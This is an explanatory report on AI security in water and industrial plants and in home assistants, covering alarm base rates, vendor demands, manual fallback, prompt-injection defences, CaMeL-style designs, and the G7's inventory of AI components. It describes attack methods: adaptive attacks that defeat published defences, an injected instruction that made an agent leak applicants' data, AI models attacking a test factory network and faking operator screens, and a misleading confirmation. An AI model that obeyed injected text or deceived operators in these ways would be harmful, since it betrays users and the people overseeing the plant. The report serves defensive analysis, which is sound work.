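Suppose the waterworks' sensors produce a million readings a day, of which ten come from real faults. A detector catches 95% of the faults and wrongly flags only 0.1% of normal readings. It will raise 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 real alarms a day on average, and 999,990 × 0.001, or about 1,000, false ones. The share of alarms that are real is 9.5 ÷ 1,009.5, or 0.94%. Catching every fault would raise it only to 0.99%, because nearly all the alarms come from the huge number of normal readings. Reducing the rate of false alarms does far more:

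| Normal readings wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9.5 | 8.7% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9.5 | 49% |

The first detector raises an alarm every 86 seconds. If each takes two minutes to check, a day's alarms need 34 hours of work. An operator may stop checking them because there isn't enough time and about 99 of every 100 are false. If the operator checks one in ten, with no good way of choosing which, he will investigate only 9.5% of the real faults, even though the detector catches 95% of them.

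An attacker can benefit from frequent alarms without knowing anything about the model. Operators will probably treat the alarm set off by an intrusion like the many others they receive. The attacker could also disturb a sensor for a few weeks until somebody mutes its alarm, and then attack the equipment it monitors.

False alarms also hinder recovery. To restore the plant from a backup made before the attack, engineers need to know when the attack began. A month of records from this detector contains about 30,000 alarms, of which 285 were for real faults of any kind. If the model gives no reason for an alarm, the engineers must check the raw readings to find the first alarm that the attacker caused. This gives some support to premise 3, though a conventional alarm set too sensitively would cause the same problem.

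Engineers can reduce the number of alarms by requiring two flags in a row before one sounds. If the detector's errors were independent, that would leave about one false alarm a day and nine real ones. In practice, a dirty sensor gives bad readings repeatedly, so the improvement would be smaller. Operators can also check an alarm against something the model does not use, such as a separate temperature sensor or the sound of the pump, and the agencies want staff to learn to do this.

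### What AI offers the defenders

The same arithmetic also supports using the detector. Only one reading in 100,000 comes from a fault, so an alarm is about 940 times as likely as a random reading to point to one. An operator who spot-checked a thousand readings a day would find a fault about once every hundred days. The detector finds nine or ten a day, if someone or something sorts its alarms.

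Earlier warnings are valuable because many plants know little about what happens on their networks. Christopher found that only 49% of respondents used detection designed for industrial systems, and only 13% had full visibility of an attack from first entry to physical effect. Anomaly detectors should also work better in plants than in offices, because plant machines exchange much the same messages every day. CISA's zero-trust guide calls detection from a learned baseline "highly effective" in plants. Security specialists interviewed for *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) said that AI gives defenders abilities they never had before, although such specialists often work for firms that sell it.

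AI may help maintenance more than security. Itron, a vendor, reports in its survey that AI has cut emergency repairs by up to 60% in some cases, though this is evidently the best case rather than the average. In the agencies' worked example, an imaginary operator wants 30 days' warning of a generator failure and would count a 25% cut in downtime as a success. A generator that fails without warning can black out as many homes as a sabotaged one, so a utility that refused all AI on security grounds might end up less reliable.

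Speed is the defenders' most difficult problem. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes tests in which the contractor Booz Allen let AI models attack a replica factory network in its laboratory. One model took just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network to the control zone. The operator with the noisy detector, which raises a thousand alarms a day, would have received about 11 in that time, most likely all false. An automatic response would be fast enough, but one that stopped a pump at every alarm would stop it a thousand times a day. CISA's zero-trust guide warns operators to limit what automatic defences may block, because they can interfere with safety-critical work. Automatic responses are therefore reasonable only where false alarms are very rare or a mistaken response is harmless, such as cutting off a vendor's remote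 login.

### Attackers have not needed the plant's AI

The incident accounts and surveys discussed here describe many attacks on plants but no confirmed attack on a plant's own AI. According to Help Net Security, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states in the six months to October 2026, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and stopped a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed any of these attacks to AI.

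Attackers have had easier ways into most plants than through AI. In November 2023, attackers took over a controller at a water station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. It was connected to the internet and still had its factory password, which Hammer and many others report as 1111. The attackers hit at least 75 controllers of that make in the US. Two months later, other attackers guessed a password in Muleshoe, Texas, and made a water tank overflow for at least half an hour. In Christopher's survey, half of all incidents involved unauthorised access from outside.

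In one recent case, AI was the attacker's tool, not the target. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security firm Dragos, describes an intruder who used Claude inside a Mexican water utility's network, where Claude identified a server that linked the office network to the plant. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* adds that the intruder failed to get into the plant and that Dragos found no sign of compromised operational systems.

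This record suggests that a waterworks should change its passwords and close its remote logins before addressing the risk of poisoned models. It also weakens premise 2 for OT, at least for now. But victims would struggle to recognise an attack on a maintenance model. If tampering made the model rate a failing pump as healthy, engineers would blame the breakdown on wear or drift, and few would think to examine the model. Even if they did, the evidence might not exist, because CISA's zero-trust guide describes logging in OT as often minimal. And if AI seldom controls equipment, attackers have so far had little reason to learn how to exploit it.

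Booz Allen's tests show how an ordinary break-in can defeat a plant's AI as a side effect. One attacking model found that a single gateway had open sessions with 14 industrial devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. It concluded that it could send them commands while also being able to "make the operator screens lie". An AI detector that took its readings through the same gateway could receive the same false readings as the operator. The tests were limited because the attacking models mostly relied on default passwords and the devices' own protocols, and needed a person's approval before anything physical happened.

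### What operators should ask of vendors

The nine agencies urge operators to demand transparency from the firms that sell them OT. Their main demands are:

- a contract that gives explicit details of the AI features in a product;
- an account of how the AI is embedded and who supplied the models, including a software bill of materials;
- the place where the models run, whether on site or in somebody's cloud;
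- notice if the vendor finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action;
- a policy on what the vendor may do with the plant's data, including whether it may train models on it;
- the ability to run on site, without a constant connection to the internet or the vendor;
- conditions for switching AI features off, with the operator in control of the switch.

The disclosure demands would tell operators whether a product contains AI and what that AI is made of, and the off switch is useful even to an operator who never learns what is inside. The demand for notices is vaguer. Every language model sometimes gives improper advice, so a vendor could read this duty as requiring a notice every day or never. A useful contract would name the behaviour that requires a notice, such as recommending a dose above a set limit. The list also does not require vendors to announce model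 changes in advance, although the agencies advise operators to watch for changes that affect safety.

A large power company can probably get such terms. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and Hammer notes that most are small and have no IT department. A town with two operators and one possible supplier has little bargaining power.

### One-way data and human approval

Before giving any technical advice, the NSA (2025), the US signals intelligence agency and one of the nine agencies, says plants should add AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks. The agencies' most practical recommendation is to keep the model outside the plant network and send data out to it. The waterworks sends its readings to a server in the office, where the model predicts which pump needs attention. Since the model has no standing access to the plant, an attacker who takes it over can't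 use it to send commands to a pump.

CISA's zero-trust guide, which isn't about AI, describes stronger versions of the same separation. Zero trust means that no user or device gets access just because it is inside the network, and that defenders plan as if an attacker is already inside too. The guide covers data diodes, which are hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. It also recommends separating safety systems from ordinary controls, so that an intruder who reaches the pumps cannot also disable the mechanism that shuts them down. Finally, it recommends that each zone of a plant be able to run without outside networks, which a zone could not do if its controls needed an AI model in the cloud.

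Sending data only one way, from the plant to the model, doesn't stop false readings from reaching the model, and the model's advice still reaches the plant through the people who read it. It also doesn't work for models that have to control equipment directly. For those models, the agencies recommend limiting what the AI can do without a person's approval, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

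Human approval adds protection only when the operator checks the recommendation against independent information. He needs time to do this and a way to refuse without stopping production. Yair's attack on Gemini bypassed a confirmation because the user did not know what he was approving. Even a trained control-room operator with a screen may approve a recommendation without reading it if the model's last 500 were right. Where checking every recommendation is impractical, the plant can set fixed limits in ordinary software so that no approval can push the pressure above 4.5 bar. The general design of these limits applies equally to home assistants.

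### Running the plant by hand

Every plant with AI needs a way to run without it. The agencies want fail-safes that return a process to conventional automation or manual control, and thresholds that trigger the change when the model's results become too poor. They also want the plant's emergency plans to include the procedure for bypassing or replacing the AI. Operators at the waterworks near Aliquippa responded to the attack there by taking the controller offline and running the station by hand.

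That takes people who know how, and the agencies warn that reliance on AI can erode the skill. An operator who has followed a model's recommendations for five years may never have balanced two pumps by ear, and new staff may never have learned. The loss stays hidden until the model fails, and an attacker may choose when that happens. This is a stronger case for premise 4 than the flat offers, because reliance can make an attack more harmful and also weaken the fallback. The agencies present skill loss as a danger, though, and don't measure how fast it happens.

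Many plants could not run by hand for long. In *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026), The IT Nerd describes an industry coalition's report that cites a SANS survey, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. Recovery often takes longer than that. Christopher found that 22% of incidents took two to seven days to put right after containment and 19% took more than a month. (The 19% is only about 14 cases, since 22% of the 330 respondents reported an incident.) The time taken to put an incident right may differ from the time taken to get the pumps running again. AI did not cause these figures, but they show the fallback that plants would have if they came to depend on it now.

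Drills without AI follow naturally from the December guidance's advice on manual skills and bypass procedures, though the guidance does not mention them. In its zero-trust guide, CISA already asks operators to review their response plans every quarter and test them at least once a year. In Christopher's survey, 39% of organisations tested their plans annually and 25% quarterly. Organisations that included frontline technicians in exercises were nearly 1.7 times as likely to report strong readiness, but respondents rated their own readiness, and well-run plants may simply be more likely both to include technicians and to be well prepared. Federal rules for US gas pipelines set a precedent by requiring a rehearsed fallback to manual operation.

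A waterworks could start by having its operators work one planned shift without the model, while a second team watches the model's alarms and stands by to step in. Any faults that only the model catches would show how much the waterworks depends on it and which skills the operators should practise. The operators may also catch faults that the model misses, which the vendor may not know about.

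## Designs that limit the damage when the AI is fooled

A waterworks that practises running without its model has accepted that the model will sometimes fail. The designer of a home assistant can make the same assumption. Training and filters can ensure that a stranger's message hardly ever persuades the model to open a window, and the rest of the system can be built so that a model that is fooled cannot open one. Most suppliers do some of both. The evidence that models can resist manipulation is much weaker than it looks. There is evidence that limiting what a fooled model can do contains the damage, but those limits also make the assistant less convenient.

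### One message in a hundred

Suppose a filter checks every message before the assistant reads it and stops 99% of injected instructions. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it stops all of 100 attempts is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so at least one gets through 63% of the time. A filter that stopped 99.9% would still let at least one through 9.5% of the time. To reduce that to 1%, the supplier would need to stop 99.99%.

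The attacker can buy the same assistant and make his 100 attempts on his own copy instead of on the resident's phone, where somebody might notice. He can then send her only the message that worked.

Repeated attempts help an attacker a great deal, but the simple calculation exaggerates the effect because real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which a strong attack fooled the model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 38% after ten and 99% after 100. Some of the test scenarios were probably much harder than others, so repeating an attack on those achieved little.

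### Twelve defences against an attacker who adapts

Researchers usually test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead tested twelve published defences with attacks adjusted to each one. In most of these attacks, a program proposed several texts, tried them on the defended model, scored how close each came to working and used the best ones to propose the next batch. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also ran a contest in which more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand.

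| How the defence works | Defences | Success of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions that restate the task or mark outside text | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Further training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta SecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the others |
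| A hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every attempt for Data Sentinel; 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

Attacks on most of these defences were originally reported to succeed at rates near zero. Meta SecAlign, for example, let through 2% of a standard set of attacks but 96% of the adaptive ones. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and at least one human contestant succeeded in every one.

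The winning texts often looked harmless. One cited a supposed company policy that required an office assistant to log a calendar change by deleting a certain file. A filter strict enough to block that text would also block a lot of genuine office mail.

The attackers had plenty of computing power, and their automated search could see how confident each filter was that a text was an attack. An ordinary criminal would lack these advantages, but once somebody with skill and computing power finds a text that works, anyone can copy it. The tests differed from one defence to the next, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. RPO and Circuit Breakers are also meant to stop users from misusing a model, rather than to stop strangers from hijacking it. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters for catching unsophisticated attacks. All twelve defences try to keep the model from being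 fooled or to notice when it has been, but none of them restricts what a fooled model can do.

### Newer models are harder to fool

Two months later, David C expressed doubt that prompt injection could ever be eliminated. He advises firms that can't tolerate the remaining risk to consider whether a language model suits the job at all. OpenAI shares his doubts. In the same month, it said of its Atlas browser that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's post *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes training an automated attacker to find weaknesses before criminals do.

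Results from 2026 are better than either statement might suggest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models. Every model fell to some of them, but only 8,648 attempts succeeded, about 3%. The rates ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. (Opus 4.5 did better here than in the test described earlier, presumably because contestants submitted many weak attacks along with the strong ones.)

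Anthropic's Opus 5, from July 2026, did better still. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers fooled it 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. They fooled the best model from another company 16.5% of the time within 15 attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios.

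This is the best evidence so far against the claim that attackers can always get into the model, but it doesn't settle the matter. If each browser scenario counts as one independent trial, no successes in 129 is still compatible with a true success rate of about 2.3%. Fifteen attempts is also very few compared with GCG, a standard automated attack, which makes 256,000 queries (512 in each of 500 steps) to refine one short text. Results can also vary greatly with the setting. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a computer through the screen, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

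Even 0.2% is a lot for a product with many users. An attacker who sent one message to each of 100,000 homes would expect to fool the assistant in 200 of them. The damage in those 200 homes depends on the rest of the system.

### Fewer powers

The oldest way to limit damage is least privilege, giving a system only the access its task requires. An assistant that reads messages aloud doesn't need permission to delete them. David C passes on a stricter version from a discussion between two developers on X, in which a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. A stranger has no right to open the resident's window, so the assistant shouldn't be able to open it while handling a stranger's message.

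Some products let users choose whether the AI can access their accounts. An October 2025 Fortune article describes a "logged out mode" in which ChatGPT can use websites without the user's account credentials. In this mode, an attacker who hijacks ChatGPT can't read the user's email, but the user can't have ChatGPT read it either.

Least privilege fails when a task requires a dangerous combination of permissions. If a resident asks an AI assistant to read a message and then adjust the heating, the assistant needs access to both. The designer then has to control how the message can affect the heating.

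### Separating reading from acting

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the rule that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must have no way of triggering a harmful action. They describe six designs that follow it to different degrees:

- an action selector, where the model picks from a fixed menu of commands and never sees the results;
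- plan-then-execute, where the model lists its actions before it reads any outside text;
- map-reduce, where a separate model reads each document and may return only something simple, such as yes or no;
- a dual model, where one model plans and uses tools while another, without tools, reads;
- code-then-execute, where the planning model writes a short program instead of a list;
- context minimisation, where the software deletes the user's request before the model words its answer, in case the request itself contained an attack.

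The fixed menu is nearly immune to injection but loses most of what makes a language model useful. The other designs keep some of that usefulness. If the resident asks which of her messages are about the boiler, map-reduce checks each message separately, so a malicious message can corrupt only the answer about that message.

### How CaMeL tracks where data came from

The best-known version of code-then-execute is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. Suppose the resident asks her assistant to send her sister the time of tomorrow's dentist appointment, and an attacker has added an event to her calendar with an instruction to open the window as its title.

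1. A planning model reads only her request. It writes a program with three steps: fetch tomorrow's events, extract the time of the dentist appointment, send the result to the sister.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. For the extraction, the interpreter calls a second model that has no tools. This model reads the events, including the attacker's title.
4. The interpreter stores the answer without showing it to the planning model, and labels it with where it came from and who may see it.
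5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the labels against its rules. One rule might be that calendar entries may go to family but not to strangers.

The attacker may well fool the reading model, but the program contains no step that opens a window, and nothing in the calendar can add one. He can still falsify the time of the appointment. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis, states the same guarantee for designs of this type, that an injection can only make an answer wrong, not add an action.

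A wrong answer can still do harm. If the resident says "open the window if it's warmer outside than in", the program includes a step that opens it, and a forged weather report can trigger that step. The reading model could also hide private notes in the text it returns, which is why CaMeL needs labels as well as two models. Labels on the data alone don't prevent every leak. If the program sends one reply when the resident's diary is empty and another when it isn't, whoever receives the reply learns whether she is busy, even though neither reply quotes the diary. The formal analysis proves that a design with labels can leak through this choice between branches.

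Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found a bigger gap in systems made of several agents. They built one from a coordinator, an agent that searched a database and an agent that sent notifications, and protected each with CaMeL. The user asked the system to summarise job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The first two agents treated an instruction hidden in the database as data and did not follow it. The coordinator then pasted the summary, including the hidden instruction, into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole text as instructions from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

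Their repair gives agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data, and the interpreter refuses to put anything from a tool into the instructions. Across five models, with 949 attacks on each, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with the repair. Older models account for most of the improvement. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5, though the researchers warn that this doesn't show immunity to stronger attacks. They ran all their tests without rules about who may receive what, so the results show that attackers couldn't add actions but not that the labels kept data private.

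Giving an assistant a memory creates a similar gap. A message on Monday could leave a note in memory that the planning model reads on Tuesday as if the resident had written it. *SPA* (2026) proposes keeping the labels on everything the assistant stores, so that text from a stranger stays marked as such.

### What the separation costs

CaMeL's planning model must write its program before seeing any of the data, which makes some tasks harder and others impossible. On a set of 112 multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Their repair lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. The restriction seems to reduce completion less for stronger models, so the loss may keep shrinking as models improve.

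*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result. The researchers wrote 60 shopping, software and household tasks in which the assistant has to change its plan as it goes, for instance because a checkout page tells it to log in first. The table gives their results for assistants built on GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, which is a separate model.

| Defence | What it does | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
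|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | 55% | 27.6% |
| Protect AI filter | Flags outside text that looks like an attack | 0% | 0.9% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore outside instructions | 55% | 9.0% |
| Tool Filter | Chooses the tools at the start and disables the rest | 8% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the whole program at the start | 0% | 0% |
| DRIFT | Starts from a plan but allows changes that pass a check | 30% | 0.8% |

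CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks, the same result as an assistant that is switched off. Tool Filter, which applies least privilege mechanically, kept removing tools that the assistant later needed. Li and colleagues regard training like Meta SecAlign's as more practical, but they tested it with only one simple, well-known attack, which succeeded 9% of the time. An adaptive attack that Nasr and colleagues ran on the same model succeeded 96% of the time, so the 9% figure is weak evidence of how well the model would resist a determined attacker.

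Both sets of results are probably right, but for different kinds of request. "Read me my messages" and "turn the heater down at eleven" are easy to plan in advance. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect that an email and calendar assistant could plan ahead for most of its uses, because what it does should rarely depend on what a stranger wrote. But the right response to "Sort out whatever the plumber needs" depends on what the plumber wrote. A supplier would need to know how often people make each kind of request before choosing a design, and neither paper measures this.

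Some suppliers are developing similar designs. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft has developed a system called FIDES, which also tracks the flow of information to block injected instructions.

### Confirmations that show the real action

A designer who can't rule out a harmful command can ask the resident to approve it. This can go wrong when the model controls the question, as in the attack that made Gemini ask a question its user never heard. In a sound confirmation, ordinary code turns the command that the software is about to send into a fixed sentence, such as "Open bedroom window?", and shows it on a screen where the model can't write. The answer applies only to that command.

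Such a question is accurate, but the resident still has to read it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that checking an email by voice is much harder than checking it on a screen. Even a careful reader can miss stolen information hidden in an email, because an attacker can encode it in characters that don't print. Confirmations suit simple physical actions better than long texts, because a short question like "Open bedroom window?" leaves no room for hidden content.

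Frequent requests for permission soon become a nuisance. Li and colleagues' assistants stopped to ask so often that the researchers had to instruct them not to. A designer should therefore save these requests for actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as opening a window late at night, and not use them for changing the temperature by one degree.

### Limits outside the AI

The conventional limits that David C recommends contain no language model. The simplest example in the flat is the heater's thermostat. If a sensor and a switch inside the heater cut the power at 24°C, no command from the assistant can make it heat the room further. A second setting could turn the heater on automatically below 12°C, which would protect the resident from an attacker who switches off her heating in January. A metal stop could keep the window from opening more than ten centimetres.

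These limits work the same way whether the bad command comes from an injected message, a backdoor in the model, a stolen password or a mistake on the supplier's server. They also don't depend on anyone understanding the model, which makes them unusually valuable in an opaque product. But the assistant must not be able to change them. If a maximum temperature is stored in the app and the assistant can change the app's settings, a fooled assistant could raise the maximum.

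Limits built into a device can also protect people other than its owner. If each of a million hijacked heaters waited a random time of up to ten minutes before obeying a remote command, their two gigawatts of demand would reach the grid at about 3.3 megawatts a second, giving grid operators time to react.

Fixed limits don't account for whether the resident wants the window open. An attacker can still do anything within the limits, and keeping her home at 24°C all summer would be unpleasant and expensive. Limits on a thermostat also don't protect the privacy of her messages.

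### Logs and rollback

When the other safeguards fail, somebody has to find out what happened and undo it. David C suggests recording the model's full input and output, along with every use of a tool. He also recommends watching for failed commands, because an attacker usually needs several tries and the failures may appear before an attack succeeds. For a voice assistant, the log should include what the loudspeaker played, since a transcript alone made the Gemini attack look like consent. A complete log also contains all of the resident's messages, so it needs protection too.

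Rollback means returning the system to a state from before the attack. In the flat, the supplier would use the log to find a copy saved before the attack, then restore the heating schedule, the system prompt and the assistant's memory, which might contain a standing instruction to read messages aloud every evening. Rollback cannot recall a forwarded email, so actions that can't be undone most need a confirmation or a hard limit beforehand.

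### Two designs for one flat

Suppose the resident can choose between two assistants that both control her heater and window. In the weak design, one model reads everything and can use every tool, and it writes its own confirmation questions. The maximum temperature is a setting in the app, and the supplier keeps only a transcript of the conversation.

In the strong design, the planning model receives only what the resident says, and a second model without tools reads her messages one at a time. An interpreter tracks where each piece of text came from. Opening the window or sending a message requires a tap on a wall panel that displays the actual command. The heater and the window have the physical limits described above. The supplier logs every command and saves a copy of the settings each night.

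| Attack | Weak design | Strong design |
|---|---|---|
| A message tells the assistant to open the window | The window may open | Stopped, because the plan has no such step |
| A message makes the assistant ask a misleading question | The resident may approve the wrong action | Stopped if she reads the panel |
| A message tells the assistant to forward her other messages | They may go to the attacker | Stopped, because the reading model sees one message at a time and can't send anything |
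| A message makes the assistant misreport what it says | She hears a false summary | Not stopped |
| A forged weather report triggers a request she really made | The window opens | The panel asks her first, and the metal stop limits the gap |
| A backdoor in the planning model adds a command | The command goes through | The panel and the physical limits contain it |
| A thief uses her password from another city | He controls the heater and the window | He can change the heating between 12°C and 24°C, but can't tap the panel |
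| An attacker takes over the supplier's servers | He controls everything | Only the physical limits are certain to hold |

The most important remaining attack is the false summary. A message could make the assistant tell the resident that the landlord wants the front door left unlocked, and no limit on the assistant's tools would stop the resident from unlocking it.

She also loses some convenience. She can't tell the assistant to do whatever her sister's message asks, or air the flat from the office. If her hands are covered in dough, she has to wash them before tapping the panel. When she has flu and wants the room at 26°C, the heater won't go that high. Each request that involves a message needs two models instead of one, which costs the supplier more and may take longer. Someone who hardly ever opens the window by voice could buy the weak assistant, leave the window unconnected and avoid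 the most alarming attack without these drawbacks.

### What the resident can do herself

A resident can limit the damage without the supplier's help or any knowledge of how the assistant works. The most effective step is to disconnect devices, because an assistant can't open a window it isn't connected to. She can also withdraw its access to her notifications or email, delete what it has stored about her, and choose a heater with its own dial and cut-off.

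Only the supplier can separate the model that reads from the model that acts, label data or change how the confirmations work, and she can't easily tell whether it has. She can run a crude test by sending herself a message that asks the assistant to switch on a lamp. If the lamp comes on, she should disconnect the window that day. If it stays off, she has learned only that the assistant resists a clumsy attack. The two designs might behave identically in this test and in months of ordinary use, so she would have to rely on the supplier's word to choose between them.

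### The European standard

ETSI's baseline standard, EN 304 223, adopted in December 2025, could give that word firmer backing. It covers AI systems in real use, including those based on generative AI, but exempts systems that academics build only for research. Its 13 principles follow five phases of a system's life: design (principles 1 to 4), development (5 to 9), deployment (10), maintenance (11 and 12), and end of life, when data and models are disposed of (13). Each principle contains detailed provisions, and ETSI (2025) counted 72 in an earlier version, published as a technical specification that April. In these provisions, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

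Several requirements match the safeguards in the strong design. Developers and operators must grant an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and must assess the risk of each. Before using an outside component, such as a licensed model, they must assess the security risks, including those specific to AI. Developers must keep an audit trail of how they operate and change their models, datasets and prompts. Operators must log what the system and its users do. Being able to restore a known good state and using independent security testers are only recommended.

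The wording leaves suppliers a lot of room for interpretation. The maker of the weak assistant could argue that the assistant needs permission to open windows because customers bought it to do that. The standard doesn't require suppliers to separate reading from acting. It requires systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks" but sets no pass mark, such as a success rate after a given number of attempts. Given how far results fell once attackers adapted, a supplier could pass a test of its own choosing and prove very little.

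The provision that could help the resident most covers security threats that developers find but can't resolve. Developers must tell the operator about these threats, and the operator must tell end-users. OpenAI and a technical director at the UK's cyber security agency admit that prompt injection is such a threat. Read literally, the standard therefore requires a heating company to warn its customers that a stranger's message could control their assistant.

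Evaluators check a system against each provision using guidance in a companion document, TS 104 216. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting standards. That deadline did not apply to companies, which follow the standard voluntarily, and the standard contains no penalties. It can still become binding through contracts, because it requires firms to vet their outside suppliers and recommends ensuring that those suppliers follow it too. For example, a heating company that is a large enough customer could refuse to buy an assistant from any supplier that does not agree to follow the standard.

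## What suppliers could disclose, and whether disclosure helps attackers

A resident can't tell how secure an assistant is by using it. The supplier knows, and could tell her, the heating company, a regulator or the public. A burglar could also read anything the supplier made public.

### A disclosure for each gap

The five kinds of opacity call for different disclosures, and the resident is not always the person who can use them.

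| What people can't find out | What would tell them | Who needs it most | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence: whether the product contains AI | A notice on the box and in the app | The resident | Choose another product, or leave the window unconnected |
| Composition: what is in it | A component inventory | The operator, and the supplier itself | Work out which homes have a flawed model |
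| Behaviour: why it did that | A record of what the model had read when it acted | Whoever investigates | Tell an attack from a bug |
| Change: when somebody altered it | A notice with each update that matters | The operator, and sometimes the resident | Repeat tests, delay the update or go back a version |
| Incident: whether somebody attacked it | A report of what happened and to whom | The resident, the regulator and other firms that use the same component | Change passwords, or close the same hole |

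A notice with only the words "contains AI" would soon be about as useful as one with the words "contains software", because Gallup found that nearly all US adults already use products that contain AI. The resident would learn more from a line about what the assistant can read and do, such as "reads your notifications and can open the window".

Explanations of behaviour are the hardest to supply honestly, because a language model's account of itself may not match what happened inside it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this by slipping hints into questions and checking whether models mentioned using them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both models are old now, and newer ones' explanations may be more accurate. The inaccuracy hardly matters for security, because an investigator can do without the model's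 own account. If an AI system opened a window unexpectedly, a log showing a stranger's message in the prompt a second before the command would be better evidence of why.

Notices of change have the opposite problem, since suppliers could send far too many. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) says that suppliers alter cloud software so often that delivering a fresh inventory each time "may overwhelm" both sides. A heating company's software could read a stream of small changes, but the resident can't. She needs to hear when the assistant gains a new power, starts reading something new or stops asking for confirmation.

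### The G7's list of ingredients

Governments have done the most work on composition, meaning an inventory of a system's components. The idea comes from ordinary software, where a flaw in Log4j showed why firms want an inventory. Log4j is a free component that records events inside thousands of products. When the flaw became public in December 2021, many firms had no list they could check to see whether they used Log4j. The US Cyber Safety Review Board reported that one federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response. Some of that work would have been necessary even with a complete list.

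In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which extends the inventory to AI. The cyber security agencies of the seven countries wrote it with the European Commission. Its lists add up to 50 elements in seven groups, which the agencies call clusters.

| Group | Elements | What the supplier records |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who wrote the inventory, when, with what tool, and a digital signature |
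| System level properties | 9 | The system's name, version and components, and how data flows between them |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, version, producers, hash, training, licence and known limitations |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Where each dataset came from, what it contains and how sensitive it is |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software needed to run the system, and a link to any list of hardware |
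| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications, and links to the supplier's security policy and to known flaws |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Results of security tests, and operating figures such as uptime |

All of this is voluntary. The agencies write that their list creates no requirements or standards, and *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from France's agency ANSSI, expects the list to change as AI does. Contracts may still give it some force. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Morgan Lewis, predicts that companies buying AI will increasingly ask for such inventories.

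The agencies considered an element for how much an AI system may decide on its own, and left it out. They acknowledged that it could help to assess the damage from a compromise, but thought that countries might deal with autonomy in other ways, including through safety rules. The omission seems a real loss, because a compromised model could do much more harm in a product that unlocks doors than in one that summarises messages. Without that element, a reader has to infer from the entry on data flow which kind of product the model is in.

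None of the 50 elements names the system prompt either. A careful supplier would still list it among the system's components, because a backdoor can be in the instructions even when the model file is clean. An inventory could also leave out the soft prompt in the Binghamton robot.

### The general list of July 2026

AI systems are also software, so the G7 agencies intend their elements to supplement the general ones for all software. CISA and 17 partner agencies updated the general elements on 29 July 2026, replacing a US list from 2021. The new version has 17 data fields, such as a component's name, version, producer and hash, and six practices for keeping the inventory up to date and sharing it. It adds nothing specific to AI and refers readers to the G7 document for that. A camera maker that wants to follow both would use the general fields for its video player and the G7's for its model.

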